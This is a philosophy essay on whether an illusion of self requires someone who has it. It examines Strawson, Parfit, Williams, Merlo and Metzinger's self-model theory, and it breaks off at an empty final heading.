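Zahavi and Kriegel, in *For-Me-Ness*, argue that for-me-ness is compatible with everything Hume observed. A person sitting at a desk experiences the books, the computer screen and the half-empty cup of coffee in a first-personal way, but she does not experience a self in addition to them. She can learn what the taste of lemon is by noticing how it differs from the smell of mint, but she has to learn what for-me-ness is by noticing what all her experiences have in common.

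A feature that never varies is hard to check, because nobody can compare an experience that has it with one that lacks it. The philosopher Jesse Prinz looked for an "I" among the qualities of experience and concluded that there was none. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that he considered only qualities that could be picked out separately, not a feature of how all of them appear.

Zahavi and Kriegel also discuss indirect evidence. If someone asks what you are doing, you are not surprised that you are reading, which suggests that you were already aware of your experience in some way. Joseph Schear, a critic of the idea, points out that you could say just as quickly that the world is more than five minutes old, although you were not conscious of that all along. He thinks it is enough that people are always *able* to think about their experiences. Zahavi and Kriegel answer that people have had years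 to become familiar with the age of the world, whereas someone who has just heard a knock at the door can report it immediately, although the experience is only a moment old.

That is a fair answer to Schear, but it supports an awareness of experiences, which is not obviously an awareness of a self. Strawson agrees with Zahavi that in every experience the subject is aware of itself. He argues that a subject feeling pain is aware of one of its own properties, and that to be aware of a thing's property is to be aware of the thing. But he denies that this basic awareness includes any sense of "me" or "mine". A newborn can feel pain without taking the pain to be its own. Strawson suspects that much of the disagreement is about words, and he may well be right.

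Albahari thinks the self is an illusion but accepts much of what Zahavi describes. Zahavi explains that Albahari distinguishes perspectival ownership from personal ownership. A person owns an experience perspectivally if it appears to her in a way it could appear to no one else. She owns it personally if she also identifies with it and takes it to be hers. Albahari connects only personal ownership with the sense of being a self. So someone can accept first-personal givenness and still deny that there are selves, although Zahavi prefers to call the givenness itself a self.

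### Being in someone and feeling like one's own

Zahavi and Kriegel distinguish two meanings of "This experience is for me." It may mean only that the experience occurs in me, which they compare to the way horse-riding requires a horse, whatever the ride feels like. Or it may mean that being mine is part of how the experience feels. They defend this second, stronger reading of "for-me-ness."

The holder premise requires only that every experience belong to someone. The objector has to show that somebody is deceived, and it doesn't matter whether the deception feels like that person's own. If a psychiatric patient reports thoughts that don't feel like her own, this may be a problem for the view that all experience feels like one's own, but it doesn't count against the claim that she has those thoughts.

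The stronger reading might even help those who deny the self. If every experience came with a feeling of being mine, people could easily mistake this constant feeling for a constant owner. Zahavi and Kriegel do not make this mistake, since they insist that for-me-ness cannot occur by itself.

"Occurring in me", on the other hand, is too weak if it means only being located inside me. Digestion occurs in Ann, and so might a misrepresentation that she doesn't experience, like the one in the fuel gauge. The holder premise requires that Ann or something in her undergo the experience, whether or not it feels like hers. Strawson's thesis guarantees roughly this.

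### Concept, grammar or fact

Strawson says that his thesis states a metaphysical truth and is not a "grammatical illusion". He is right that it needs more than grammar to support it. English has the word "experiencer" to go with "experience", but it also has an "it" in "it is raining", and as Struhl points out, nothing does the raining. We can't tell from grammar alone whether a pain is more like a bending, which needs something that bends, or more like raining, which doesn't need something that rains.

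The argument for the thesis is that if an experience is felt, something must feel it. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that "Not all likeness is likeness for." One coin is like another even if nobody compares them. But "what it is like" to be in pain does not refer to a resemblance between pains, so such examples don't refute Strawson. A critic would need to describe a pain that hurt even though nothing felt it.

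The reviewer's other question, which is harder to answer, is what Strawson adds by saying that every experience has a subject, since he thinks the subject is ultimately the experience itself. His view seems to imply that an experience has an experience, which the reviewer finds weird. Strawson does not mind if his opponents say "subjectivity" where he says "subject", provided they accept his term as well. His thesis is therefore very hard to dispute, but it also claims very little.

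In this weak sense, the thesis is best understood as a conceptual truth about felt experience. Anyone who accepts that a pain is felt already accepts that it has a subject in Strawson's sense. Someone who rejects felt qualities altogether, as Frankish does, can accept the thesis but deny that it applies to anything.

If the subject has to be something more than the experience, as a branch is more than its bending, the thesis becomes a substantive claim that doesn't follow from the meaning of "experience". It may still be true, since the pains we know about occur in living animals, which are much more than their pains. The branch comparison makes the two claims easy to confuse, because a branch is there before the wind bends it and is usually still there afterwards. This part of the comparison doesn't fit the subjects Strawson prefers, which last no longer than their experiences.

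### Ann asleep

If the illusion of self is best understood as a false belief, the objector must also show that beliefs need a holder. Ann still believes in her inner owner during dreamless sleep, when she has no experiences. Strawson classes beliefs, along with knowledge of a language, as mental phenomena that are not experiences, so his argument that an experience must be like something for someone doesn't apply to beliefs.

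Strawson assumes in *Selves* that experience has gaps. If a subject exists only while it has an experience, no such subject exists to hold Ann's belief while she sleeps without dreaming. Hume wrote that during sound sleep he "may truly be said not to exist", and on that view nobody is there to believe anything until Ann's perceptions return. Descartes could have avoided this difficulty because he thought that the mind is always conscious, but John Locke objected, as Strawson recalls, that "every drowsy nod" shakes this doctrine.

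There is a different reason to think that beliefs have holders. Ann's belief that she has an inner owner consists largely in what she is ready to do and feel. She would say yes if asked whether she has one, and she would worry about what will happen to it when she dies. This readiness has to belong to something, as fragility belongs to a vase. While she sleeps, it can belong to Ann or to her brain.

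But a vase is not conscious, so a readiness can belong to something without belonging to a conscious subject. The objector has to add that only things that are sometimes conscious can have beliefs. This is plausible for a belief like Ann's, which is closely connected with hope and fear, but Strawson's argument about experience does not establish it.

Nothing so far guarantees that whatever has Ann's experiences also holds her beliefs. A subject that lasted only as long as one experience could feel her fear of death, but it could not keep her belief in an inner owner overnight. Strawson allows that "subject" can also refer to a whole human being, who continues to exist between experiences. If the objector wants a single subject that feels the fear and holds the belief, the obvious candidate is Ann, the human being, and most people who deny the self accept that she exists.

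## Whether thinking can be described without a thinker

Someone who wants to say that the illusion of self exists but no one has it could try to describe Ann's belief without mentioning Ann. Lichtenberg suggested talking about thinking the way people already talk about the weather.

### What Lichtenberg wrote

Lichtenberg suggested describing thinking without a thinker in a notebook he kept between 1793 and 1796. "It thinks, we should say, just as we say it lightnings," he wrote, adding that we already say too much if we translate Descartes's *cogito* as "I think". Philosophy Now's *Cogito Ergo Sum* gives the usual interpretation, that Descartes could legitimately conclude only that "there is thinking going on". Other readers attribute to Lichtenberg the bolder view that thoughts have no thinkers.

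Lichtenberg probably meant neither. Doerksen (2023), in *Finding Oneself in the World*, points out that philosophers often overlook how the remark begins. Lichtenberg says that some of what comes before our minds does not depend on us, while some does, or at least we believe so, and he asks where the boundary is. Steven Tester, a Lichtenberg scholar, connects this with a passage in which Descartes observes that some of his ideas seem to depend on his will and others don't. A tune that comes into a woman's head while she washes up does not seem to be her doing, but a sum she works out does. Lichtenberg worries that we can't tell where a thought came from just by having it.

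Three scholars read Lichtenberg in ways that leave him with a subject of thought. Hennig, in *Lichtenberg's Point*, concludes that Lichtenberg meant we are often the passive subject or medium of our thoughts, which are still ours, much as our heartbeats are. Guenter Zoeller, who stresses Lichtenberg's debt to Immanuel Kant, thinks Lichtenberg reduced the "I" from the agent that starts thoughts to an observer that accompanies them, while a part of the mind we are not conscious of produces them. Tester adds that Lichtenberg was too cautious about metaphysics to deny even that the self is a substance.

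If they are right, Lichtenberg does not help someone who denies that there are subjects. Even if the thought that an inner owner is thinking her thoughts came to Ann unbidden, as the tune does, she would still be the one who has it. Hennig adds that Descartes could accept all this, because he never claimed that we actively produce every thought we have.

The stronger claim now associated with Lichtenberg is that the occurrence of a thought does not justify inferring a thinker. If that is true, the occurrence of an illusion might not justify inferring that somebody has it.

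### Williams's test

The English philosopher Bernard Williams, in a 1978 book on Descartes, tested whether "thinking is going on" could do the work of "I am thinking". He started with two impersonal reports:

- It is thought: P.
- It is thought: Q.

The impersonal reports "It is thought that P" and "It is thought that Q" do not imply that anyone or anything has had the single thought "P and Q". Suppose Ann thinks that it is raining, while her neighbour, who has not noticed the weather, thinks that Ann's washing is on the line. Then it is thought that it is raining, and it is thought that the washing is on the line, but the thought "It is raining and the washing is on the line" has not occurred. If Ann had had both thoughts, she would probably have put them together and run outside. The impersonal reports would have been the same, so they leave out something that matters.

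Williams also considered pairs of conflicting thoughts. Suppose there is a thought that nothing is in doubt, and there is also a doubt. Williams held that the doubt should make the thought false only if both occur in the same "thought-world". For example, if Ann thinks that she has no doubts, a doubt of her own would make that thought false, but her neighbour's doubt would not.

The obvious remedy is to say where each thought occurs. Williams tried "It is thought at place A", but "place" is only a figure of speech here, and he thought the natural literal replacement was a name. The report then becomes "A thinks", which mentions a thinker, so the attempt to do without one fails. *Descartes’ Flash of Insight*, a defence of the cogito, goes much further, concluding from this test that without a self no two thoughts could be connected and even the parts of a single thought would not hold together.

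Davies, in *The Impersonal Formulation of the Cogito*, replies that a failure to combine two thoughts does not show that they have different thinkers. People often miss simple consequences of what they think, and some of their thoughts contradict each other. Ann could know that it is raining and know that the washing is out, yet not put the two together. So "Ann thinks P and Q" does not follow from "Ann thinks P" and "Ann thinks Q" either, and naming a thinker does not make the inference valid. Davies also says that a doubt anywhere makes it false that there is no doubt. The neighbour's doubts fail to make Ann's thought false only if her thought was about her own mind, and Williams gave no good reason to restrict it in that way.

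Davies is right about the inference. But an absent-minded Ann still differs from two neighbours who each know half of the story. Ann could put her two thoughts together just by attending to them, whereas the neighbours would have to talk to each other. According to Davies, the impersonal way of speaking has no basis for telling thought-worlds apart, so thoughts that belong to different ones cannot create a problem for it. That avoids a contradiction but ignores the difference between Ann and the neighbours. A defender of impersonal reports does better to find a way to mark that difference without mentioning a thinker.

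### Lives and bodies instead of thinkers

Williams conceded that such a way might exist, and the English philosopher Derek Parfit thought there were many. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he proposed assigning each thought to a particular life, or to the life that depends causally on a particular body. The thought about the rain then occurs in the life that depends on one body, and the thought about the washing in the life that depends on another. The reports now differ in the right way, and neither refers to a thinker.

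This would achieve nothing if "a life" just meant whatever one person lives through. Parfit therefore explained what unites a life in terms of causal connections between experiences, such as quasi-memory. An apparent memory of an experience is an accurate quasi-memory if the experience occurred and caused the apparent memory in the right way. Ordinarily people can remember only their own experiences, but quasi-memory is defined without specifying whose experience it was. So Parfit could use it to connect experiences without first assuming that they belonged to the same person.

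Surgery for epilepsy gives us reason to think that names were never the right remedy. In some patients, surgeons have cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. Parfit (1999), in *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes*, describes in simplified form what happens when such patients are tested. A woman looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When a message asks for the only colour she can see, she writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. It seems that she sees red and sees blue, but has no experience of seeing both. We can't tell from her name which of her experiences occur together, so "A sees red" and "A sees blue" leave out the same sort of fact that Williams found missing from the impersonal reports. To include that fact, we have to mention her two streams of consciousness.

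The philosopher John McDowell suggested that the woman contains two lesser subjects, one for each stream. But investigators do not start by counting subjects. If anything, as the British philosopher Christopher Peacocke pointed out, they count the streams first and work out the number of subjects from them. Parfit saw no need for the extra subjects and preferred to say that one woman has two streams.

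This answers Williams, who needed something to mark which thoughts occur together and supposed that only a thinker could do so. But it does not show that any thought lacks a thinker, since Ann's body is still the body of a woman who can think about her washing.

### Describing everything except the people

Parfit went further in 1984 and claimed that we could *fully* describe our thoughts and experiences without saying that anyone has them. He accepted that people exist, but held that a person's existence consists in there being a brain and body and a series of connected events. He later compared this with the view that a nation's existence consists in people interacting in certain ways on a territory. Someone who had described all those people and what they did would not need to add the nation as a further item. Parfit agreed that "I think, therefore I am" is true, but objected that Descartes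 had not shown the thinker to be something separate from a brain and body.

In 1999, Parfit wrote that his claim about a full impersonal description "was a mistake". One problem was that a description can be complete for one purpose but not for another. A biographer who knew all the facts about Ann's body, thoughts and experiences could work out any further truths about her. But to write her autobiography, Ann would have to refer to herself.

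The philosopher Quassim Cassam raised the more serious problem. When Ann thinks "I am late", the content of her thought depends partly on whom it is about. To describe that content fully, we have to say that the thought is about Ann, which implies that Ann exists. Parfit accepted that this refuted his claim, but not that it refuted his view of persons. To describe the thought "That is my audio system" fully, we also have to say which audio system it is about, but an audio system may still be nothing more than some components working together.

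Parfit held on to the more modest idea that beings with no concept of a subject would understand reality no worse than we do. The beings he imagined live as we do and have concepts of bodies, thoughts and sequences of thoughts. Where one of us would say "I am angry", they say "Anger has arisen here." A mountaineer among them wonders, "Should this include a crossing of that ridge of ice?", where "this" means the sequence of thoughts and acts in which the question occurs. Similarly, people who spoke only of water flowing continuously in a certain pattern, and never of rivers, would fail to notice that there are rivers but could understand the flowing perfectly well.

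But there would still be rivers, and Parfit says his imagined beings would still be subjects. He distinguishes thinking about an experience without thinking of its subject from thinking that an experience might *have* no subject. He argues only that the first is coherent, which is compatible with the holder premise.

He was less sure about experiences that have no subject. He had assumed that our concepts guarantee a thinker for every thought, but by 1999 he allowed that our concept of a thinker might require something more than a thought, and that a thought might sometimes occur without this extra thing. He also did not think that the need for a brain would settle the matter, because even if every thought is a change in a brain, it takes a further argument to show that the brain is the thinker.

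Sydney Shoemaker offered such an argument. According to Parfit, Shoemaker held that an event counts as a thought only because of its role in a larger system of mental states that depends on a persisting body, and that such a system constitutes a thinker. This argument fits Ann's belief particularly well, because a state of her brain could hardly be the conviction that one unchanging owner has all her thoughts unless it was connected with other beliefs about thoughts, owners and the passing of time. If a system of such states constitutes a thinker, then her belief has a holder, whether or not it feels like anything to believe it.

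### Peacocke and Burge in defence of Descartes

Peacocke argues that conscious states and conscious subjects depend on each other. A conscious state is one that there is something it is like for its subject to be in, and a conscious subject is something that can be in such states. Strawson's subject thesis is similar. If Peacocke is right, Descartes can infer a thinker from a conscious thought, because every conscious thought has a thinker.

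Peacocke also has to explain how Descartes could know this about his own case. Merlo's *A defence of Lichtenberg* quotes Peacocke's reconstruction of the cogito, which begins with a particular conscious thinking, moves to the judgment "I am thinking", and ends with "I exist". The starting point is an event, and Descartes can use it without already having described it to himself in the first person. Peacocke thinks the concept of thinking permits the step from this event to "I am thinking", because a person has that concept only if she treats her own conscious thinking as a conclusive reason to judge that she is thinking.

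The American philosopher Tyler Burge appeals to reasoning instead. Suppose Ann believes that the library is open and then remembers that it is Sunday. She has to give up her belief immediately. If her neighbour has the same belief, she can tell him what day it is, but she can't change his mind for him. The report "It is believed that the library is open" doesn't specify who must reconsider. "Ann believes that the library is open" isn't enough either, because Ann would first have to realise that she is that Ann. Burge concludes that nobody can fully understand reasoning without the concept "I", which picks out the beliefs that one must revise directly in response to reasons. He adds that if a true theory of reasoning needs this concept, the concept refers to something.

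Parfit's mountaineer is a possible counterexample. He asks whether "this" should include a crossing of the ridge, decides that it should, and sets off. "This" seems to pick out the decision he must act on, which Burge thought only "I" could do. But if "this" works so much like "I", perhaps the mountaineer is still thinking in the first person and using a different word for it. Parfit considered that possibility and rejected it. Before a brain transplant, one of us might ask "Will the person who wakes up be me?", while Parfit's imagined beings could ask only whether the same brain and the same sequence of thoughts would continue. That difference is real, but it concerns survival rather than reasoning, so it does not refute Burge's argument.

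*Descartes' Flash of Insight* gives a quicker argument against the critic, which is that anyone who says "it thinks" and understands the words must be aware of thinking them, and so must already accept "I think". This assumes that to be aware of a thought is to be aware of it as one's own. Parfit's beings are aware of their thoughts only as "these" thoughts, so a critic of Descartes who finds such beings coherent will not accept the assumption.

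### What the critics have to show

The philosopher John Campbell agrees that people know they exist but denies that they learn it from the cogito. Someone who judges "That man is smoking" already assumes that the man is there. Campbell argues that, likewise, nobody can know that she is thinking unless she already knows that she exists. If she were really open-minded about whether she exists, she might say, "I am thinking, if there is any such person". Lucy O'Brien replies that thinking is an activity of a subject, so anyone directly aware of the thinking is also aware of the subject and doesn't need to assume it. A Lichtenbergian would ask why thinking must be an activity of a subject.

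Campbell's argument is about how people come to know that they exist, and it barely weakens the holder premise. Ann's illusion could belong to Ann even if nobody could learn of her existence by examining the illusion.

Merlo imagines two communities that disagree about the self. The "monoselfists" believe that each normal human brain gives rise to one self, which does the thinking. The "poliselfists" believe that each brain gives rise to several selves that think together, perhaps one that senses, one that deliberates and one that desires. When a poliselfist notices a conscious thought, she judges "We are thinking" and refuses to judge "I am thinking". She understands the word "I", and may believe that God, who has only one self, can use it truly. Merlo stipulates that experience feels the same in both communities, and that the poliselfists have a great deal of evidence for their view, though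 that evidence may be misleading.

The poliselfists would be misusing the concept of thinking if it guaranteed a single thinker for every thought. Merlo doubts that they are misusing it, because we already say that a union believes the management is being unreasonable, or that a jury believes a defendant innocent when not every juror does. One could object that unions and juries consist of people who each think, but Merlo answers that a group's thought may still have no single author. So he holds that reflecting on the concept of thinking could not entitle Descartes to "I am thinking", but at most to "Either I am thinking or we are thinking".

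Merlo also replies to a version of Augustine's point. Shoemaker had argued that "I think" is beyond doubt because being deceived is itself a kind of thinking. According to Merlo, there could be deception "without a single deceived subject". This is consistent with the holder premise, although it sounds like a denial out of context. The poliselfists have more subjects than the rest of us, and each of their illusions has more than one holder. This may trouble the objector later, because a self is supposed to be single.

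The case is weaker for conscious illusions than for beliefs, since people often attribute beliefs to unions but seldom headaches. Merlo relies here on some scientists and philosophers taking group consciousness seriously as a hypothesis, which suggests that the idea is at least coherent. He also sets aside whether experience reveals a self, and he agrees that we exist and know it.

Doerksen asks less of Descartes's critic than anyone else does. Williams objected that "thinking is going on", if meant as an objective fact, goes beyond what consciousness reveals, just as Descartes's conclusion does. Doerksen agrees, but says the critic need not assert it, only point out that Descartes has not ruled it out. Similarly, a defence barrister can show that the case against one suspect is unproven without proving that someone else is guilty.

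Doerksen extends this to Peacocke and Burge. She is willing to grant Peacocke that every conscious state has a subject, but the critic can then ask how Descartes knows that what is now going on is a conscious state rather than something very like one that needs no subject. She answers Burge in the same way, by asking whether what is going on is really reasoning. The critic thus gives up even Lichtenberg's assurance that there is thinking. Doerksen admits that this sounds strange and that nobody could investigate the possibility in the ordinary way, because a world without subjects would have no investigators. She does not claim that anyone ought to worry about it, and says that in most contexts it may be reasonable to set it aside.

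This reply is little help to someone who calls the self an illusion. If what is going on might only resemble a conscious state, then the supposed illusion might only resemble an illusion. A philosopher who avoids the holder premise by doubting whether anything ever appears to be the case, or whether there are any beliefs, also loses her grounds for the error premise.

### "It falsely seems that there is a self"

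A philosopher who denies that subjects exist might try to state her view impersonally, as "It falsely seems that there is a self," but as it stands this sentence fails Williams's test. Suppose it seems to Ann that there is a self, while her neighbour, like Hume, looks inside and has no such impression. "It seems that there is a self" and "It does not seem that there is a self" then contradict each other, though each looks like a fair report of one person's experience. In the same way, "It is raining" and "It is not raining" conflict until someone adds that the first is about Leeds and the second about Cairo.

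Parfit's method supplies the missing place: "In the life that depends on Ann's body, it falsely seems that there is a self." Some would object that this sentence is incomplete, because whatever seems to be so must seem so *to* someone. Parfit considered a similar objection about what experiences are like. He saw no need to add "for its subject" to "This experience is exactly like that experience", which is already complete, unlike the fragment "This experience is exactly like". "Seems" is a harder case because it so readily takes a "to", but "It seems that the bridge is closed" is complete without one. The grammar, at least, does not rule out the impersonal report.

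Cassam's objection is more of a problem. Ann believes that *she* has a self, not merely that there is one somewhere, and a full account of that belief has to say that it is about Ann. The denier could replace it with the belief that there is a self "here", where "here" stands for a sequence of thoughts. One of Parfit's imagined beings might have a belief like that. But the belief that needs explaining is Ann's own, which makes her worry about what will happen to her when she dies.

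Even if some impersonal sentence states a complete fact, the illusion may still belong to someone. When an astronomer writes "A solar flare was seen at twelve noon", one of Parfit's examples, the sentence doesn't mention an observer, but someone saw the flare.

To refute the holder premise, a critic would need an actual case of a false appearance or belief that no conscious subject has. Parfit's beings are subjects, Merlo's poliselfists have several selves each, and Doerksen says only that a case without a subject has not been excluded. That possibility is still a reason to doubt the premise. The doubt defeats Descartes's purpose, because he was looking for something that could not be doubted. But an objector who only thinks it very likely that every illusion has a holder can accept the doubt, as people accept the bare possibility that they are dreaming.

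The same doubt is not enough for a philosopher who says outright that nobody has the illusion of self, because she is claiming that there actually is thinking without a thinker. On this point Doerksen agrees with Williams that her claim, too, goes beyond what is simply present.

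## Metzinger's account of an illusion that is no one's

Metzinger says outright that nobody has the illusion of self. His self-model theory of subjectivity also explains in detail how such an illusion could arise. He published a German version in 1993 and a much longer English one, *Being No One*, in 2003. If his explanation doesn't require anyone to be deceived, it gives critics of the holder premise the actual case they need.

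### How an organism comes to seem like a self

The theory starts with representations, which Metzinger (2008) describes in *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity* as states that stand in for something else. A state of Ann's brain can stand in for the cup on her table, or for something merely possible, such as the cup falling off. Her brain combines many such states into a single model of the world around her.

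Much brain activity is unconscious, so the theory must also explain what makes part of this model conscious. Metzinger (2005), in *Précis*, a summary of his book, gives three minimal conditions. The creature must be able to use the content for many purposes at once, such as attending to the cup, thinking about it and reaching for it. The content must seem to be present now. The creature must also be unable to recognise the model as a model. A creature that met only these conditions would experience a unified world, frozen in the present, but would not experience itself as being anyone.

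Human beings also model themselves. In *Being No One*, a talk with the same title as the book, Metzinger (2004) mentions a meteorology department's computer, which simulates the weather. Other systems simulate information-processing systems, and one that simulates itself has a self-model. The conscious part of Ann's self-model consists of her bodily sensations, her mood and the thoughts she is aware of having. When she wakes up and wants to go to the refrigerator, her brain has to coordinate what she senses with how she moves, and on Metzinger's account it switches on the conscious self-model to do this.

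The best evidence that people have such a model comes from amputees. Some of them feel a phantom arm where the real one used to be, and in some cases the phantom feels paralysed for years. The neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran had patients put their good arm into a box beside a mirror, so that its reflection appeared where the missing arm would be. He then asked them to move both arms together. As Metzinger tells it, a patient looking in the mirror says he can move his phantom for the first time in twelve years, and when he closes his eyes it freezes again. Metzinger says the self-model is moving, which is a natural conclusion since there is no arm to move. But the experiment supports only the claim that people have a model of the body that can be wrong about the body, and leaves open whether anyone has an inner owner.

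Metzinger uses what he calls transparency to explain the impression of being someone. During the talk he held up a pocket computer and told the audience that, however hard they tried, they could not experience their visual representation of it *as* a representation. The brain constructs the representation so quickly and reliably that people can't attend to the earlier stages. They therefore seem to be in direct contact with the computer, as if they were looking through a clean window. Some conscious states are not transparent. For example, when Ann wonders whether it will rain, she is aware of having a thought that could be false.

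According to Metzinger, the self-model is transparent too. He considers the objection that a model of the whole organism is "only a system model" and has nothing to do with being a self, and answers that the model's transparency connects it to being a self. Ann's brain represents Ann, and because she can't notice that this is a representation, she seems to herself to be in direct contact with someone. Metzinger thinks that people also experience this someone as indivisible, as having an unchanging core and as able to exist independently of everything else. This someone closely resembles the inner owner Ann believes in.

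Metzinger gives two explanations for why people never evolved to recognize the model as a model. One is that doing so would have used energy without any benefit, because our ancestors needed to know where the food was, not that a brain state represented it. The other, which Schmidt quotes from the book, is that a system that represented its own representing would have to represent that as well, and so on without end. Transparency stops this regress before it uses up the system's resources.

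The theory can also explain why Mary Analogue still gets stage fright after accepting every argument against the self. Transparency is a limit on what she can attend to, and learning a theory doesn't remove it. Metzinger therefore accepts the bold prediction that if someone's attention improved enough for her to recognise her whole self-model as a model, and nothing else changed, her sense of being a self would disappear.

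But transparency can't show that there is no self. The pocket computer was real, although everyone in the hall had a transparent representation of it. In *Reply to Livet* (2006), Metzinger denies that transparency implies that the represented thing exists. It doesn't imply that the thing fails to exist either, so his denial of selves has to rest on parsimony. In *Reply to Gallagher* (2006), he describes the theory as a search for the minimal conditions under which the experience of being a self can arise. If an organism and its model are enough to produce the experience, we don't need to suppose that a self exists as well.

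### The logical mistake

At the end of a 2005 lecture in Berkeley, Metzinger said that the self is not an illusion. A blog post about the lecture, *Metzinger* (2013), quotes him as saying that the claim that it is one "contains a logical mistake". His reasons were that there is no truth or falsity on the level that the theory describes, and that there is nobody in the system who could have an illusion. Anyone who still calls the self an illusion has to say that it is "no one's illusion".

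The first reason is an attack on the error premise. One might say that if the self-model is just a process in Ann's brain, it is no more true or false than her digestion. Metzinger can't consistently say this, because he writes in the *Précis* that a system without a self "can certainly misunderstand itself", and to misunderstand something is to get it wrong. His theory also treats the self-model as a representation, and it is hard to see how something could represent Ann without being able to represent her wrongly.

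The second reason attacks the holder premise and also seems to be Metzinger's reply to Baker's question about who is doing the confusing. Near the end of the book, in a passage Schmidt quotes, Metzinger calls this talk of confusion "only an introductory metaphor" and says that no one is confusing herself with anything. Two years later, though, he again described people as systems that constantly confuse themselves with their self-models. The second reason succeeds only if there is a kind of mistake that can occur without anyone making it and is still enough like Ann's to be called an "illusion".

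### A wrongly drawn map

Like the stuck fuel gauge, a map that shows a river on the wrong side of a village is wrong even if nobody ever reads it and so nobody is deceived.

The map may still depend on people, because a blue line stands for a river only by convention. Metzinger can avoid this problem for brain states, because he thinks the self-model has a biological purpose. It evolved to help organisms control their bodies, and a state with such a purpose can serve it badly even if nobody has ever interpreted the state. I think this answer is reasonable, but it establishes only that a self-model can misrepresent in the way the map does. The map in the drawer deceives nobody, so deception requires something more than misrepresentation.

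One candidate is use in guiding action. Metzinger describes systems that use a single model of themselves as bodies to control their movements, but need not be conscious. His possible examples include primitive animals and sleepwalkers. A sleepwalker who has recently moved house might turn left at the top of the stairs, as she used to do to reach her old bedroom, and walk into a wall. Her mistake has consequences, unlike the surveyor's. But if she experienced nothing, then nothing seemed to her to be so, and it would be odd to say that she was under an illusion.

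A brain in a vat is the opposite case. Scientists keep the brain alive and stimulate it so that its experience continues as before. Metzinger says the brain would now misrepresent almost everything about itself, since it no longer has a body. He thinks it would very plausibly still experience itself as having one, given what is known about dreams and hallucinations. Its self-model guides no action, yet philosophers standardly use such a brain as an example of massive deception. So conscious experience seems to be enough for an illusion, even without action.

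Metzinger is more cautious about whether the brain would have false beliefs about itself, and whether it would be an epistemic subject, meaning something that can know things or be mistaken about them. He answers that this depends on the details of the thought experiment. That is fair for beliefs, which may need connections to the world that the brain has lost. It's less convincing for appearances, because if the brain still has an experience of waving its arms, that experience has a subject in Strawson's weak sense.

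Consciousness therefore involves a subject, so a consciously experienced misrepresentation already has a holder of this minimal kind. Believing what appears, and acting and worrying accordingly, requires a more substantial holder, and Ann is clearly one. Her self-model is conscious and guides her actions, and she fears for her inner owner when she thinks about death. The unread map has none of these features, so it gives no reason to think that Ann's illusion could belong to no one.

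Metzinger could avoid this conclusion by denying, as Frankish does, that anything is felt. But his theory is supposed to explain the conscious experience of being someone. In Nautilus' *You Can't Upload Your Self Into Virtual Reality*, he says he doesn't doubt that there is a robust experience of self-consciousness.

### Does a real self have to be a thing?

Zahavi, who treats the minimal self as a feature of experience, asks why a self would have to be a thing hidden behind experience to be real. Metzinger denies that the self is a substance, meaning something that could continue to exist if the body, the brain and everything else disappeared. Zahavi can agree with that. The philosopher Tim Bayne even accepts an explanation much like Metzinger's, in which the brain produces a virtual self at the centre of experience. But Bayne concludes that such selves are "as real as selves get" (quoted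 in Schmidt).

Metzinger's best answer is that he didn't invent the requirement. If people experience themselves as having an unchanging core, then what they experience is neither the minimal self nor the virtual self, and he is right that no such core exists. But it is doubtful that everyone experiences themselves this way. Strawson, for example, had no sense of an inner someone who would last even until his next lecture.

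Metzinger has become more doubtful about introspection too. In the interview *Splendor and misery of self-models* (Metzinger, Limanowski and Millière 2018), he compares the search for the simplest form of selfhood to checking whether the refrigerator light goes off when the door is shut. Opening the door to look turns the light on. Similarly, a meditator who looks inward for a bare sense of self creates a feeling of making an effort to attend, and so a more elaborate sense of self than the one she sought. Metzinger concludes that nobody can know bare selfhood by introspection, though scientists might establish from outside that it occurs.

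This is a problem for anyone who defends a minimal self by looking inward for it. But Metzinger also says that people's reports about the innermost core of the self are bound to reflect their theories. That surely includes reports of an unchanging core, so his doubts also weaken his answer to Zahavi. The rest of their dispute is largely about the word "self". If the word means a lasting inner owner, Metzinger can deny that selves exist without denying anything Zahavi has described.

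### Gallagher's real body

Gallagher (2005), in *Metzinger's matrix*, argues that a self generated through bodily action and dealings with other people is real unless we assume a Cartesian notion of reality. In a passage that Schmidt quotes, he says that his experience of his own existence is not an illusion because it is generated "by my real embodiment". But an experience can have a real cause and still be inaccurate, as when the amputee's brain generates the experience of an arm he doesn't have.

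In his reply, Metzinger accuses Gallagher of being the Cartesian. Gallagher had described the lived body as "the body I live", which Metzinger thinks makes the body like a horse and the "I" like its rider, who could in principle change horses. On the self-model theory there is no rider, and when Ann says "I", she refers to the whole system, including her brain, body, self-model, history and social context. She does this through her self-model, usually without noticing.

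This deals with the rider, but it concedes much of what Gallagher wanted. If "I" refers to a real woman, then Ann's sense of self is about something that exists, and she has got that thing wrong. That sounds more like misperceiving a coat as a burglar than like hearing a voice in an empty house. (Tom McClelland goes further and argues that whatever bears the self-model is the self.)

### Schmidt on the evidence for brains

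Metzinger calls waking experience an "online hallucination". He means that the brain constructs it much as it constructs a dream, but keeps adjusting it to information from the senses. He also says that all the content of experience is hallucinatory, because it presents things as happening now, and physics doesn't pick out any moment as now.

Schmidt objects that this undermines the theory's own evidence, because scientists learn about brains by looking at things. A researcher who measures activity in a patient's brain has to read the result off a screen. If her experience of the screen is a hallucination, she has no reason to think there is a brain in front of her, let alone a self-model in it. Schmidt cites the philosopher Graham Harman, who complains in *The Problem With Metzinger* that objects end up with the same shadowy status as the self.

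This is a strong objection to the claim that all experience is hallucination. In reply to Gallagher, Metzinger admitted that his book assumes scientific realism without independent argument. Scientific realism is roughly the view that science describes a world that exists whether or not anyone experiences it. Metzinger needs this assumption to appeal to neuroscience at all, but it prevents him from treating the researcher's view of the screen as a mere hallucination.

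Metzinger would do better to drop the word "illusion". A researcher's experience can be accurate even though her brain constructed it, just as a weather simulation can correctly predict rain. She can check her experience against instruments and ask her colleagues what they see. Schmidt considers a similar fallback position, that we can trust experience only if it has support from elsewhere. He replies that the support for believing in tables consists of more experiences, and that a lack of support for the self would not prove that the self is unreal.

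The first reply is too demanding, because if experiences could never support one another, nobody could know anything about tables, whether or not selves exist. But the second reply is right. Metzinger can keep his evidence for brains only if an experience can be accurate even though the brain constructs it. He then can't conclude that the self is unreal just because the brain constructs the experience of being a self. His remaining argument, from economy, gives a reason to doubt that selves exist but doesn't prove that they don't.

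### Who "the system" is

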